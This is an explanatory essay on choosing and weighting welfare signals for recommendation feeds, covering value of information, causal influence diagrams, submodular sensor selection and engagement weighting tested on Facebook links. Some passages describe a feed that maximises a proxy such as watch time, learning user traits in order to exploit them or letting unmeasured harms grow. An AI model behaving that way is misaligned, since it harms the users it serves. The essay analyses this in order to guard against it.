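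Which survey is better depends on the stakes. In the launch decision above, the cautious survey is worth 0.23 and the 80% survey is worth 0.62. Suppose instead that the change is for young teenagers and the loss from harm is 100 rather than 10. Without a survey, the team shouldn't launch. The 80% survey is now worth nothing, because even its most reassuring result leaves a 2.4% chance of harm, which is too high to launch. The cautious survey is worth 0.58, because a reassuring result from it lowers the chance of harm enough to justify a launch.

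With three states, it is even easier to find two signals where neither is better for every decision. In Blackwell's example, adapted to sleep, one signal never fires if there is no harm, fires half the time if the harm is mild and always fires if it is severe. A second signal is nearly pure noise, firing 49%, 50% and 52% of the time in the same three states. Suppose a team cares only whether the harm is mild, and thinks no harm and severe harm are equally likely. The team learns nothing from the first signal, which fires half the time whether or not the harm is mild, but learns a tiny amount from the second. This decision is contrived, but the theorem covers every decision.

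Economists have proposed looser rankings for this reason. *Weighted Garbling* (2024) proposes one that, when there are two states, compares only the most extreme beliefs each signal can produce. It still can't rank the cautious survey against the other, because each produces the more extreme belief in one direction. *From Blackwell Dominance in Large Samples to Renyi Divergences and Back Again* (2019) shows that two signals that can't be ranked on their own may become rankable once the decision-maker also has a third. So which signal is better can depend on what the platform already collects.

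The theorem sometimes settles a practical question. Suppose a platform knows that 5% of its users watch after 2 a.m. and that 20% of all users sleep badly. It wants to know whether the two are unrelated or whether 40% of the night viewers sleep badly. It can ask night viewers how they sleep, ask bad sleepers when they watch, or ask people outside either group. Blackwell showed in 1951 that, for problems of exactly this form and a given number of interviews, it is best to interview people with the rarest characteristic, whatever the decision, which here means the night viewers.

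### Influence diagrams

A designer can sometimes use an influence diagram to show, without any numbers, that a signal is worthless. The diagram represents a decision problem, with arrows showing what affects what. Its nodes are decisions, utilities (what the decision-maker maximises) and chance variables (everything else). An arrow from a variable to a decision means that the decision-maker knows the variable's value when choosing.

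Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019) use causal influence diagrams to work out what a system has an incentive to observe in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*. They define an observation incentive as a positive value of information. In their example, an app recommends how many calories to eat to improve the user's fitness. The right number depends on physical activity, which the app can't observe, so it uses a step count from a fitness tracker. It also has an estimate of walking distance based only on the step count. The app has an incentive to observe activity and the step count, but not the estimated walking distance, which adds no information beyond the step count. Information about whether the user's gym clothes are dirty would also help, particularly if the user doesn't wear the tracker in the gym.

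The general test has three parts:

1. The variable must not be an effect of the decision, because nobody can observe an effect before deciding. A feed could use last night's sleep to choose tonight's videos, but not tonight's sleep.
2. The decision must affect some utility. Otherwise no information can improve it.
3. There must be an open path between the variable and that utility, given the decision and everything else the system observes.

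A path may follow arrows forwards or backwards. If it runs through a chain of causes or a common cause, observing the middle variable closes it, so observing the step count closes the path between walking distance and activity. If two arrows meet at a common effect, the path is closed until someone observes that effect or one of its consequences. For example, a noisy neighbour and a gripping video can each keep someone awake. Learning that the neighbour was quiet doesn't change how likely it is that the person was watching a gripping video, unless we already know that they were awake.

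A variable that fails the test has zero value whatever the probabilities and utilities are, while one that passes has positive value for at least some choice of them. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) proves both claims for systems that make a single decision. It proves the second by constructing a case where the variable has positive value. *Toward a Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Insoluble Decision Problems* (Carey, Lee and Evans, 2024) describes the simplest kind of case, a coin flip in which the system scores 1 for naming the side that came up. The system scores 1 if it sees the coin and 0.5 on average if it doesn't, so seeing the coin is worth 0.5.

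The value of one more signal can depend on what the system already observes. *Agent Incentives* gives another example, in which a university's model predicts applicants' grades and race affects grades only through the quality of the applicant's high school. Race adds nothing to the prediction when the high school is already an input, but it becomes informative if the designers remove the high school. Similarly, a measurement of when a user goes to bed may be redundant while a platform records late-night views, but become useful if the platform stops recording them.

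Later research extends the test to systems that make many decisions, as a feed does in one session. Van Merwijk and colleagues prove a version for systems that retain the relevant information from earlier decisions. This version removes useless arrows one at a time, because removing one can make another useless. For systems that forget relevant information, Carey and colleagues prove that part of the best existing test can't be relaxed, but it is still unknown whether the whole test finds every useless observation.

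The test doesn't measure how much a signal is worth. The survey with 50% false alarms is worth nothing, but it passes the test because there is an open path from the survey through the harm to people's utility. *Agent Incentives* acknowledges that its methods can't compare the strength of different incentives, and that they require the designer to know what causes what. It is sensible to use a diagram to rule signals out, then calculate the value of those that remain.

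### Whose utility?

A signal can be useless for a system's objective but valuable to the people who use the system. Suppose a feed that maximises watch time has to decide at midnight whether to play another video automatically. Having to get up at six makes a late night worse for the user but, in this example, doesn't affect how long they watch, so knowing about it wouldn't help the feed increase watch time.

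In the diagram, the early start and the autoplay decision both affect lost sleep, and autoplay also affects watch time. The only path from the early start to watch time runs through lost sleep, where two arrows meet, and then through the decision. This path is closed, so the system has no incentive to find out when the user gets up. If the objective were people's utility, including sleep, an open path would run from the early start through lost sleep to utility, and the signal could have value.

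The launch decision is a numerical example of the same result. Suppose the new ranking formula raises watch time by 3% whether or not it harms sleep. A system that maximises watch time will launch it either way, so even perfect information about the harm is worth 0 to the system, although it could be worth 1.0 to the users.

A signal's worth to a system that maximises a proxy therefore depends only on what it reveals about the proxy. If people with early starts also tend to stop watching sooner, the system has an incentive to learn who has an early start, perhaps so that it can show those people its most gripping videos first. It may also infer the early start from other data, as the fitness app infers activity from steps.

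A team should therefore use people's utility, not the system's objective, to calculate whether a signal is worth collecting. The formula also assumes that whoever makes the decision will act on the answer in people's interests. If the team launches whatever raises watch time, the survey is worth 0 to users as well. A system that uses a signal to pursue a different goal can leave people worse off than if nobody had collected it.

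### What if the numbers are guesses?

The team is guessing that the chance of harm is 10% and that the harm is five times as large as the gain. Almost any product decision relies on guesses like these. The team only needs to know whether the survey's value exceeds its cost, and it can use a sensitivity analysis to check how far the guesses could be wrong before the answer changes.

The next table varies the chance of harm and keeps the other figures from the launch decision. It uses the survey that catches 80% of harm and has a 10% false alarm rate.

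| Chance of harm | Best choice without a survey | Value of perfect information | Value of the survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch | 0.10 | 0 |
| 5% | Launch | 0.50 | 0.21 |
| 10% | Launch | 1.00 | 0.62 |
| 20% | Hold back | 1.60 | 1.04 |
| 30% | Hold back | 1.40 | 0.66 |
| 50% | Hold back | 1.00 | 0 |

If the survey costs 0.2 per user, it is worth running for any chance of harm between about 5% and 42%. Team members who put the chance at 8% and 35% would disagree about whether to launch, but they should agree to run the survey. If the chance of harm is 10%, the survey is worth running for any loss between about 5 and 71. Its value is highest when the team is close to indifferent between launching and holding back, which is also when people are most likely to argue.

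Overconfidence is a more worrying problem. A team that wrongly believes the chance of harm is 1% will calculate that the survey is worth nothing, so it will never collect the evidence that would correct its estimate. Sensitivity analysis helps only if the range tested includes the true probability. One safeguard is to base the range on how often past changes caused harm, rather than on how the team feels about this one. Even then, the analysis will miss any harm that the team left out of the model.

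Health economists usually handle the same difficulty with new treatments by simulation. They draw thousands of sets of plausible values for the uncertain quantities and calculate how well each treatment does in each set. The expected value of perfect information is the average result of choosing the best treatment in each set, minus the average result of using the one treatment that is best on average. For the launch decision, 5,000 draws would include about 500 harmful cases. Always launching would average about 0.8 and choosing separately in each case would average about 1.8, so the difference is again 1.0.

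*Cost-effectiveness of early intervention in psychosis in Latin America* used 5,000 such runs to test its model of Chilean services. It calculated the value of perfect information for everyone the services would affect, then the value of learning individual quantities, to find which mattered most to the decision. *Cost-effectiveness of direct surgery versus preoperative octreotide therapy*, on treatments for a type of pituitary tumour, set out a sequence that a product team could copy. The analysts first calculated the value of perfect information as an upper limit. They would estimate the value of learning particular quantities and of an actual sample only if that limit suggested more research could be worthwhile.

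This doesn't show that the method leads to better spending. In *Value of Information*, Minelli and Baio (2015) argued for using the method to set research priorities, but reported that funders mostly relied on consensus among experts and other interested parties. Analysts also tend to leave out the figures a funder would need to choose between two study designs, which are the value of sample information and the net benefit after the costs of research. *Value of information analyses for advanced cell therapies*, a systematic review, found no study that reported either. The review suggests that analysts need better data on what the studies would cost.

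Health economists can also express very different benefits in a standard unit, the quality-adjusted life year, which combines length of life with health. No comparable standard exists for weighing an hour of lost sleep against an evening's entertainment. A product team can ask users how they would make that trade, though the answers will be rough, or it can calculate how bad the harm would have to be for the survey to be worth running. In the launch decision, with a survey cost of 0.2, the loss would have to be about 5, or roughly two and a half times the gain. People may find it easier to agree that lost sleep is at least that bad than to agree on an exact figure.

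## Which set of signals should be chosen on a limited budget?

A platform that can't afford every available signal has to choose a set, and a set is usually worth less than the sum of its members' separate values. Engineers have the same problem when they place sensors. They list the possible positions and give every set *A* of positions a score *F*(*A*), such as the number of people that a set of water-quality sensors would protect. They then look for the highest-scoring set they can afford. A designer interested in welfare can do the same with possible signals.

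Suppose the team behind the video feed worries about four harms. It weights each harm by how much good the team could do if it found out about that harm: 5 for lost sleep, 4 for loneliness, 3 for overspending and 2 for misinformation. The score for a set of signals is the total weight of the harms it covers, with each harm counted once even if several signals cover it. The team has a budget of 10 and four signals to choose from.

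| Signal | Harms it covers | Cost | Value alone | Value per unit of cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | Sleep, loneliness | 6 | 9 | 1.50 |
| Night-use log | Sleep | 2 | 5 | 2.50 |
| Payment log | Overspending | 2 | 3 | 1.50 |
| Complaint sampling | Overspending, misinformation | 4 | 5 | 1.25 |

The survey and complaint sampling together cost 10 and score 14, because they have no harm in common. The survey and both logs also cost 10 but score only 12, because the survey and the night-use log both cover sleep. If the team values each signal separately and looks for the highest total, it will choose the survey and both logs, because their separate values add up to 9 + 5 + 3 = 17.

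In practice a signal detects only some cases of a harm, so a second signal about the same harm still adds something, but much less than it would alone. If the survey detects 80% of lost sleep, the log detects 50%, and their misses are independent, together they detect 90%. The log therefore adds 50 percentage points if it is the only signal, but 10 if the survey has already been chosen.

### Diminishing returns and the greedy algorithm

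Mathematicians call a score submodular if it has diminishing returns. Formally, for every set *A* contained in a larger set *B*, and every signal *s* outside *B*,

*F*(*A* ∪ {*s*}) − *F*(*A*) ≥ *F*(*B* ∪ {*s*}) − *F*(*B*).

In words, a signal adds at least as much to the smaller set as to the larger one. The night-use log adds 5 to an empty set and nothing to a set that contains the survey.

Finding the best set is NP-hard even if all signals cost the same, which means that no known algorithm solves every large case in a reasonable time. The greedy algorithm is a simple substitute:

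1. Start with no signals.
2. Calculate how much each remaining signal would add to the set chosen so far.
3. Add the signal that adds the most.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the budget runs out.

George Nemhauser, Laurence Wolsey and Marshall Fisher proved in 1978 that when all signals cost the same, the greedy set scores at least 1 − 1/*e*, or about 63%, of the best possible score. This holds if the score is submodular, starts at zero and never falls when a signal is added. As Krause, McMahan and colleagues explain in *Selecting Observations against Adversarial Objectives*, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a higher fraction unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

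To prove this, suppose the budget allows *k* signals, and consider the gap between the current score and the best possible one. Adding all *k* signals from the best set would close the gap. Because of diminishing returns, the gains from adding each of those signals separately sum to at least the whole gap, so at least one of them would close at least 1/*k* of it. The greedy choice closes at least as much. Each step therefore leaves at most 1 − 1/*k* of the gap, and *k* steps leave at most (1 − 1/*k*)^*k* of the original gap, which is always less than 1/*e*, or about 37%.

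The guarantee is stronger for small sets. Crowley and Esnaola (2024), in *Submodularity of Mutual Information for Multivariate Gaussian Sources with Additive Noise*, give it as 1 − ((*k* − 1)/*k*)^*k* for *k* signals, which is 75% for two and 67% for five.

Suppose the team can afford two of three equally expensive surveys. The first covers sleep and loneliness and is worth 9, the second covers sleep and overspending and is worth 8, and the third covers loneliness and misinformation and is worth 6. The greedy algorithm takes the first survey and then the second, which adds only 3 because sleep is already covered, for a total of 12. The second and third surveys together are worth 14, the most of any pair, so the greedy choice is 86% as good as the best one.

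### Temperature sensors, water pipes and blogs

Much of this method comes from research on physical sensors. *Near-Optimal Sensor Placements in Gaussian Processes* (Krause, Singh and Guestrin, 2008) used data from 54 temperature sensors in a laboratory to work out where to place a smaller number. It fitted a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the temperature in one place from readings in others and estimates how uncertain each prediction is.

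A common approach was to put each new sensor wherever the model was most uncertain. This tends to place sensors along the edges of a building, where they provide information partly about the area outside the walls. Krause and colleagues instead maximised the mutual information between the places with sensors and the places without, which is how much the sensor readings reduce uncertainty about the places without sensors. They proved that finding the best set is NP-complete and that a greedy algorithm finds a set within a factor of 1 − 1/*e* of the best.

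They also showed how to check any choice, whatever method produced it. Because of diminishing returns, the best affordable set can't score more than the current set's score plus the sum of what each other affordable signal would add to it. In the three-survey example, the greedy set scores 12 and the remaining survey would add 2, so the best possible score is at most 14. The team then knows, without finding the best set, that its choice scores at least about 86% as high.

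Greedy choices often do much better than the guarantee. *Optimal Experimental Design for Gaussian Processes via Column Subset Selection* (Chen, Ji and Saibaba, 2026) presents a different method, based on matrix algebra, that scored only slightly better than a greedy algorithm in the paper's experiments.

In 2007, Jure Leskovec and co-authors used the same greedy algorithm to place sensors in water pipes and to choose which blogs to read. The water network had 21,000 junctions, according to lecture slides by Leskovec (2009), and the researchers ran 50 machines for a month to simulate 3.6 million ways contamination could spread through it.

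The algorithm saves time by using diminishing returns. The value a signal adds never rises as the set grows, so its value from last round is an upper limit for this round. The algorithm first recalculates the value of the signal at the top of last round's list. If that value is still higher than the other signals' old values, the algorithm chooses that signal without recalculating the rest. On one large water network, this cut the time needed to choose 20 sensors from about 30 hours to one.

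The scores for blogs and water sensors have the same form. A water sensor is useful if it detects contamination before many people drink the water, and a blog is useful if it covers a story before many other blogs do. For a platform, the score could be the number of people who avoid a harm because a signal revealed it early.

The choice of blogs depended heavily on whether the researchers' budget limited the number of blogs or the number of posts. When it limited blogs, the algorithm chose large ones, and the reader had to get through 10,710 posts. When it limited posts, the algorithm covered the stories equally well with 1,500, partly by choosing blogs that summarise what others have found. The best set of signals for a platform may likewise depend on whether the team budgets money or hours of users' attention, because complaint sampling takes up staff time and a survey takes up users' time.

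### Signals with different costs

When signals differ in cost, it seems natural to choose the one that adds the most per unit of cost. The next table shows what happens to the four harms under this rule.

| Round | Survey | Night-use log | Payment log | Complaint sampling | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.50 | 2.50 | 1.50 | 1.25 | Night-use log |
| 2 | 0.67 | – | 1.50 | 1.25 | Payment log |
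| 3 | 0.67 | – | – | 0.50 | Survey |

The team ends up with the set that scores 12. The night-use log looks like good value for its cost in the first round, but the team later buys the survey to learn about loneliness, and the survey also covers sleep, which the log already covered. If the team had ignored costs and chosen whichever signal added the most each time, it would have picked the survey (9) and then complaint sampling (5), for a total of 14.

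Ignoring costs can also lead to very poor choices. Suppose one signal is worth 10 and uses the whole budget, while ten others are worth 9 each, cover different harms and cost a tenth of the budget each. The rule that ignores costs picks the first signal and scores 10, when the other ten together would have scored 90.

The rule that divides by cost has the opposite weakness, as an example in Leskovec's slides shows. In round figures, a log costs 0.1 and is worth 0.2, while a survey costs 10 and is worth 10. The log gives more value per unit of cost, so a team following the rule with a budget of 10 buys the log first and then can't afford the survey.

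Running both rules and keeping the better result fixes the problem. The set chosen this way always scores at least (1 − 1/*e*)/2, or about 32%, of the best possible score. For the four harms, this method finds the best set.

A team with four signals doesn't need a greedy algorithm, since it can check all 16 possible sets by hand. Even 20 signals make only about a million sets, which a computer can score quickly if each score is a simple sum. Greedy algorithms are useful when the list is very long or each score takes a long simulation. For example, there are about 10^68 ways to choose 20 junctions out of 21,000. A platform choosing from thousands of possible survey questions might have a list that long.

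Most research on sensor placement assumes identical sensors. *Multi-type Sensor Placement for PDE-based Bayesian Inverse Problems* (Maio, Alexanderian and colleagues, 2026) covers sensors that differ in what they measure, their accuracy and their cost. For example, a hydrologist might measure either water pressure or the concentration of a dissolved substance. This is closer to the designer's problem, since a survey and a log differ in all three ways. The paper describes the repair above and adds a faster algorithm that evaluates only a random sample of the remaining sensors at each step.

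Its guarantee requires the score to be submodular. The score here is the expected information gain, which is submodular if the readings depend linearly on the unknown quantities, the uncertainty follows a normal distribution and the sensors' errors are uncorrelated. Surveys are likely to fail the last condition, because someone in a bad mood may answer every question gloomily.

### Signals that are useful only together

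A seemingly irrelevant question can be useful when its answers share a source of error with the answers to another question. Suppose a survey asks people how well they slept and how they liked the weather, and their mood affects both answers. The weather answer reveals nothing about sleep by itself, but it indicates the person's mood, which helps the team interpret the sleep answer. The weather question therefore becomes useful once the survey also asks about sleep, which is the opposite of diminishing returns.

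*Near-optimal Nonmyopic Value of Information in Graphical Models* (2012) gives the extreme case, in which a yes-or-no quantity *Z* is "yes" exactly when two others, *X* and *Y*, differ. If *X* and *Y* are independent and each is equally likely to be "yes" or "no", learning only one of them reveals nothing about *Z*, but learning both determines *Z*.

Session length could be informative only when combined with the length the viewer intended. Suppose intended and actual sessions are each either short or long, and all four combinations are equally common. A session goes badly if its length doesn't match the intention, either because the viewer stayed too long or because there was nothing worth watching. If the team knows only one of the two lengths, the chance of a bad session is still 50%. If it knows both, it can tell for certain whether the session went badly. A greedy algorithm would choose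 neither signal, because neither helps on its own.

This symmetry is artificial, and a team would usually worry more about sessions that run too long. In this example, a quarter of sessions run too long, and knowing that a session is long raises that chance to 50%. But if a prompt to stop is worth the annoyance only when the chance is above 60%, neither the session's length nor the intention is useful without the other.

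The same paper proves that information gain does have diminishing returns under fairly weak independence conditions. For example, it is enough for the signals to be independent of one another once the quantity of interest is known. The weather question breaks this condition because mood affects both answers.

A team can deal with complementary signals by listing a promising pair as a single item with a combined cost. Twenty signals make only 190 pairs, so the team could test them all, though it would miss any group of three that is useful only as a whole. An influence diagram can also help the team find complementary signals. In the diagram, mood and sleep both have arrows to the answer about sleep, so the weather question gives no information about sleep until the team has that answer. Wherever two arrows meet at something the team plans to measure, it is worth asking what else affects the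 measurement.

### Reducing uncertainty or improving decisions

Much research on choosing sensors aims to reduce uncertainty. *Optimal Experimental Design for Infinite-dimensional Bayesian Inverse Problems Governed by PDEs* (Alexanderian, 2020), a review of the field, describes the goal as minimising uncertainty about a model's unknown quantities. That goal is reasonable when the model describes groundwater and people want to know where the water goes, but it is a poor one for a platform, because a signal can greatly reduce uncertainty about something that doesn't matter.

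In the launch decision, learning the size of the gain removes one bit of uncertainty, the amount in a fair coin flip, while learning whether the change is harmful removes 0.47 bits. A team that aimed to remove the most uncertainty would therefore investigate the gain, even though knowing about the harm is worth 20 times as much.

In *Optimal Value of Information in Graphical Models*, Krause and Guestrin (2014) score a set of signals by either the uncertainty that remains after seeing them or the expected utility of the best action at that point. The utility score is better for welfare, but it doesn't always have diminishing returns, even when information gain does.

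The survey that catches 80% of harm with a 50% false alarm rate is worth nothing by itself. If the team runs two such surveys with independent errors, alarms from both raise the estimated chance of harm to 22%, which is enough to justify stopping the launch. The pair is worth 0.64 − 1.8 × 0.25 = 0.19 per user, and a third survey would add about 0.10. A greedy algorithm that started with no surveys would never choose the first one, because it adds no value alone.

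The team can also save money by waiting for the first survey's result before deciding whether to run the second. If each survey costs 0.11 per user, running both costs 0.22, which is more than they are worth. But the second survey matters only if the first raises an alarm, which happens 53% of the time. If the team runs it only then, the expected cost falls to 0.17 and the plan is worthwhile. Krause and Guestrin call this a conditional plan, as opposed to a subset chosen in advance. It has no advantage in the temperature model, because the remaining uncertainty there depends on where the sensors are and not on their readings.

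Finding the best set of signals is sometimes easy. Krause and Guestrin give efficient algorithms for chains, in which each variable depends directly only on its neighbours. If a person's sleep on one night depends on earlier nights only through the night before, a team could use these algorithms to choose which nights to ask about.

Other cases are much harder. Many calculations are fast on polytrees, which are networks with only one route between any two variables. Even so, Krause and Guestrin proved that choosing the best *k* signals for a decision in a polytree is NP^PP-complete, and researchers believe such problems are significantly harder than NP-complete ones. Krause and Guestrin also describe scheduling several correlated sensors as "wildly intractable".

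Calculating the value of just one given set of signals is also very hard (#P-complete), even if a single hidden cause affects all the signals and nothing else connects them. This is because 30 yes-or-no signals have about a billion possible combinations of answers, and each combination could call for a different action.

These results are limited to finding exact answers in the hardest large cases. A team with five signals has only 32 combinations to consider, and a team with a longer list can estimate the value of a set by simulation. That team may still miss the best set, but it is more likely to go wrong by misjudging how signals relate to harms.

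### Average coverage and worst-case coverage

A set with a high total score can still leave one serious harm unobserved. Suppose the budget for the four harms falls from 10 to 6. The night-use log and complaint sampling together now have the highest score, 10, but they leave out loneliness, which has a weight of 4. The survey scores 9, and the largest harm it leaves out is overspending, which has a weight of 3. A team should choose the survey if it cares more about the largest gap than the total score, and the log and complaint sampling otherwise.

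Krause, McMahan and colleagues treat the worst case as a game. The designer chooses a set of sensors, and an opponent who can see them chooses whichever test the set does worst on. In a water network, the opponent might be a poisoner who knows where the sensors are.

The greedy algorithm can do very badly in this game. Suppose one specific question catches all cases of lost sleep, another catches all cases of loneliness, and two vague questions each catch a different 10% of the cases of each harm. The team can ask two questions and wants to maximise the share of cases it catches for whichever harm it covers worse. A greedy algorithm starts with a vague question, because either specific one would catch no cases of the other harm. It then adds the other vague question and catches 20% of each harm, whereas the two specific questions would have caught every case of both.

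The paper's alternative, called Saturate, works as follows:

1. Guess a level of coverage that every harm should reach.
2. Cap each harm's coverage at that level, so that extra coverage earns nothing, and take the average over all the harms.
3. Use the greedy algorithm to raise this average until every harm reaches the level.
4. If the resulting set is affordable, guess higher. If not, guess lower. Repeat until the guesses settle.

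The greedy algorithm works on the capped average, though it fails on the worst case itself, because the capped average is submodular. With a guess of 100%, a specific question raises the average to 50% and a vague one only to 10%, so Saturate chooses both specific questions.

If Saturate is allowed to exceed the budget somewhat, it finds a set of signals whose worst-case score is at least as high as that of the best set within the budget. It needs at most 1.7 times the budget when no signal covers more than two harms and each harm is either fully covered or not covered at all. Krause, McMahan and colleagues prove that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm that stays within the budget can guarantee any fixed fraction of the best possible worst-case score.

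Planning for the worst case may make average results only slightly worse. The researchers tested Saturate on 50 years of rainfall data from 167 places in the Pacific Northwest. Sensors chosen to reduce uncertainty at the most uncertain place lowered average uncertainty about as much as sensors chosen to lower the average.

A ranking algorithm that maximises the measured attributes can gain by sacrificing whatever the signals leave out, even though it has no intent to harm. This is a good reason to take the worst case seriously. But the set whose largest gap is smallest isn't always the best choice, because a strong optimiser may make every uncovered harm worse, and the total loss then matters more than the largest one.

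The team can allow for this by weighting each harm by how bad it could become if the feed were free to increase it, rather than by how much of it there is today. Suppose loneliness has a weight of 4 because it does 40 units of harm to each person affected and currently affects 10% of users. The other three harms each affect half of users, so they do 10, 6 and 4 units of harm per person. With a budget of 6, the team would choose the log and complaint sampling under the original weights. In the extreme case where the feed spreads every uncovered harm to all its users, that choice leads to a loss of 40 from loneliness, while choosing the survey leaves overspending and misinformation uncovered, for a loss of 6 + 4 = 10.

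Saturate is more useful when a team can't tell which uncovered harms the system will increase. If only overseers see the signals, the ranking algorithm can't respond to them directly, so the average is a more reasonable guide. Even then, the company may gradually favour features whose harms don't show up in the audit.

### Has anyone used these methods for human welfare?

Nobody seems to have published a case of a platform using these methods to choose its well-being surveys, logs and sensors. Their applications are nearly all physical. Alexanderian's review mentions seismic imaging, natural gas networks and forensic medicine, among others. Its example closest to human welfare is an epidemic model, where the task is to choose when to count infected people.

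More recent work covers a similar range of applications. Maio and colleagues tested their algorithm on models of fluid flow and of locating a source from sensor readings, while Chen and colleagues used theirs on thin liquid films and sea temperatures. *Schur-MI* (Jakkala, O'Kane and Akella, 2026) calculated mutual information up to 12.7 times faster, so that a robot boat could decide where to take measurements while it mapped a lake.

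Physical sensing is easier partly because engineers can predict how a sensor will perform before they buy it, using equations for how water moves or readings from a trial with many sensors. A platform has no equations for loneliness, but it could run a trial in which a few hundred volunteers wear sleep trackers, answer detailed questions every day and share their usage logs for several weeks. The team could then test how well each cheaper set of signals predicts the detailed measurements, and permanently use the best set it can afford.

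Volunteers in such a trial may differ from other users, and the relationships between signals and harms may change once the feed starts to optimise for a signal. The trial also can't show how much loneliness matters compared with overspending.

Disagreement about the weights sometimes matters little. With a budget of 10, the survey and complaint sampling cover all four harms, so they are the best choice whatever the weights are. But if the survey costs 7 instead of 6, the team can't afford both, and the best score falls from 14 to 12. If the survey misses most lonely people, the team has paid for coverage it doesn't have. Checking what each signal costs and detects would be a better use of the team's time than arguing over whether loneliness should have a weight of 4 or 5.

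## How faithful and how precise must a signal be?

A signal about welfare can respond to the wrong thing, as clicks do when a headline misleads people. It can also be too scarce to support good predictions, as survey answers often are. Most platforms have signals of both kinds and must decide how much to rely on each. They usually predict several behaviours for every item, multiply each prediction by a weight and rank the items by the total. Milli, Pierson and Garg (2023), in *Choosing the Right Weights*, worked out what the weights should be.

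The model has one user and two items from competing producers, and the user would value one item more on reflection. Each behaviour has three properties. Its value-faithfulness is how much higher, on average, the system's prediction of the behaviour is for the better item than for the worse one. Its noise is the variance of the prediction error, which tends to be higher when the system has little data. Its strategy-robustness is how hard it is for a producer to get more of the behaviour without improving the item.

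A platform can estimate faithfulness by surveying people about items they have seen. If people clicked on 60% of the items they valued and 40% of the others, clicks have a faithfulness of 0.2. If they shared 15% and 3%, sharing has a faithfulness of 0.12. Sharing scores lower because it is rarer, even though a share is much stronger evidence of value than a click. Faithfulness therefore means little until a team compares it with noise on the same scale.

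### The best weights for users

If producers don't manipulate anything, the weight on a behaviour that serves users best is its faithfulness divided by its variance. Suppose predicted clicks have a faithfulness of 1 and a variance of 1, in arbitrary units, while predicted survey answers have a faithfulness of 3 and a variance of 9. The survey answers should then get a third of the clicks' weight, even though they are three times as faithful.

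With independent errors, the chance that the better item ranks first is

Φ( Σ *wf* ÷ √(2 Σ *w*²*σ*²) ),

where *w* is a signal's weight, *f* its faithfulness and *σ*² its variance, the sums run over all the signals, and Φ gives the share of a standard normal distribution below a given value. The 2 is there because the predictions for both items contain errors.

| Signals | Weights (clicks : survey) | Better item ranks first |
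|---|---|---|
| Clicks alone | – | 76% |
| Survey alone | – | 76% |
| Both, weighted by faithfulness | 1 : 3 | 78% |
| Both, weighted equally | 1 : 1 | 81% |
| Both, with the best weights | 3 : 1 | 84% |
| Both, after more answers cut the survey's variance to 1 | 1 : 3 | 99% |

A team that weights the signals by faithfulness alone gains almost nothing from combining them, because it triples the noisier prediction. Those same weights are best once the survey is precise.

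### Paying for precision

With the best weights, the formula simplifies to Φ(√(*S*/2)), where *S* is the sum over all the signals of *f*²/*σ*², each signal's squared faithfulness divided by its variance. Clicks contribute 1 to *S* and the original survey contributes 9/9 = 1, so they do equally well alone. The more precise survey contributes 9.

A team can use these contributions to compare prices. Suppose the survey's variance is inversely proportional to the number of answers, so that each further batch of the original size adds 1 to *S*. A classifier with a faithfulness of 2, a variance of 1 and independent errors would add 4. Buying four more batches of answers or building the classifier would each raise the chance of ranking the better item first from 84% to 96%, so the team should choose whichever is cheaper.

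The signals' contributions to *S* add up, but each additional unit of *S* raises the chance by less. The first unit raises it from 50% to 76%, the second adds 8 points, and the eleventh adds 0.3. The score is therefore submodular, so the greedy algorithm's guarantee applies. If all signals cost the same, the team doesn't need the guarantee, because the signals with the largest *f*²/*σ*² always form the best set. None of this holds if the signals share a source of error, as survey answers do when a bad mood affects all of them.

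The model overstates the value of precision. It gives clicks the same positive faithfulness for every pair of items, so perfect predictions of clicks would always rank the better item first. But clickbait gets more clicks than many better videos, and for those pairs, predicting clicks more accurately makes the system more likely to rank the worse item first. Suppose the faithfulness of clicks still averages 1 but varies between pairs with a standard deviation of 1. Perfect predictions of clicks would then rank the better item first only 84% of the time. With the same variation, a perfectly predicted survey with an average faithfulness of 3 would do so 99.9% of the time. A team whose predictions are already precise should look for a more faithful signal instead of more data.

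Milli and colleagues found a related problem when they simulated many items. The formula worked well when all valued items were alike, but not when they differed in how readily people clicked on them or recommended them to others. With the simulation's settings, the formula gives recommending 13% of the total weight, when about 27% would be best. This error only lowers the chance that a valued item ranks above an unvalued one from about 98% to 97%.

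### When producers respond

Producers can increase a user behaviour without improving the item, for example by writing a misleading title. In the model, two producers each weigh the chance of ranking first against the effort this takes. Manipulation is equally hard for both, so they make the same effort. These efforts cancel, so the better item ranks first exactly as often as before. The weights that are best for users therefore stay the same, however easy the behaviours are to manipulate.

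The producers lose, because each has to spend effort just to keep up with the other. The effort they put into a behaviour is proportional to its weight divided by how hard it is to manipulate, so they are better off when faithful, hard-to-manipulate behaviours get more weight. Producers waste little effort both when predictions are so noisy that the ranking is random and when they are so precise that a little manipulation can't change the order.

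Users still have reason to care about manipulation. Suppose only the producer of the worse item writes misleading titles, which raises its predicted clicks by 1. Clicks then no longer favour either item. Combining clicks and the original survey with the old weights now puts the better item first 69% of the time, so the team would do better to use the survey alone, which does so 76% of the time.

The model also assumes that manipulation leaves the item itself unchanged, but Facebook's experience suggests otherwise. When the company introduced emoji reactions, it gave each of them five times the weight of a like. After evidence that angry reactions were promoting misinformation and toxic content, it cut the weight of those reactions to four times that of a like, then one and a half times, then zero. According to a leaked company document quoted by Milli and colleagues, European political parties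 felt a change to the algorithm had forced them to "skew negative" and take more extreme positions. That affects everyone who reads the parties' posts.

Strategy-robustness is hard to measure in advance because producers take time to adapt and learn from one another. The paper suggests asking them, which takes little effort and is probably as good as any other available method.

### A test on Facebook links

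Milli and colleagues tested the formula on a dataset of about 70 million links shared on Facebook. The dataset records how many people viewed each link and how many responded with a like or one of five emoji reactions: love, haha, wow, sorry and anger. The researchers set the value of a love at 1 and the value of every other reaction at its correlation with loves. They used the same correlation as the reaction's faithfulness. To estimate noise, they resampled the links 100 times and checked how much their predictions changed.

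They then calculated weights from each month of 2017 and used them to rank the following month's links, leaving out any with fewer than 100,000 views.

| Weights | Method | Largest weights |
|---|---|---|
| User-optimal | Faithfulness divided by variance | Loves and wows |
| Faithfulness only | Correlation with loves | Loves and likes |
| Facebook's own | Five for each emoji reaction, one for a like | 19% on each emoji reaction, 4% on likes |

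The user-optimal weights produced more value than either alternative. Their top links also contained less misinformation, according to Facebook's outside fact-checkers, and came from sites that experts rated more highly. The paper gives the sizes of these differences only in a chart.

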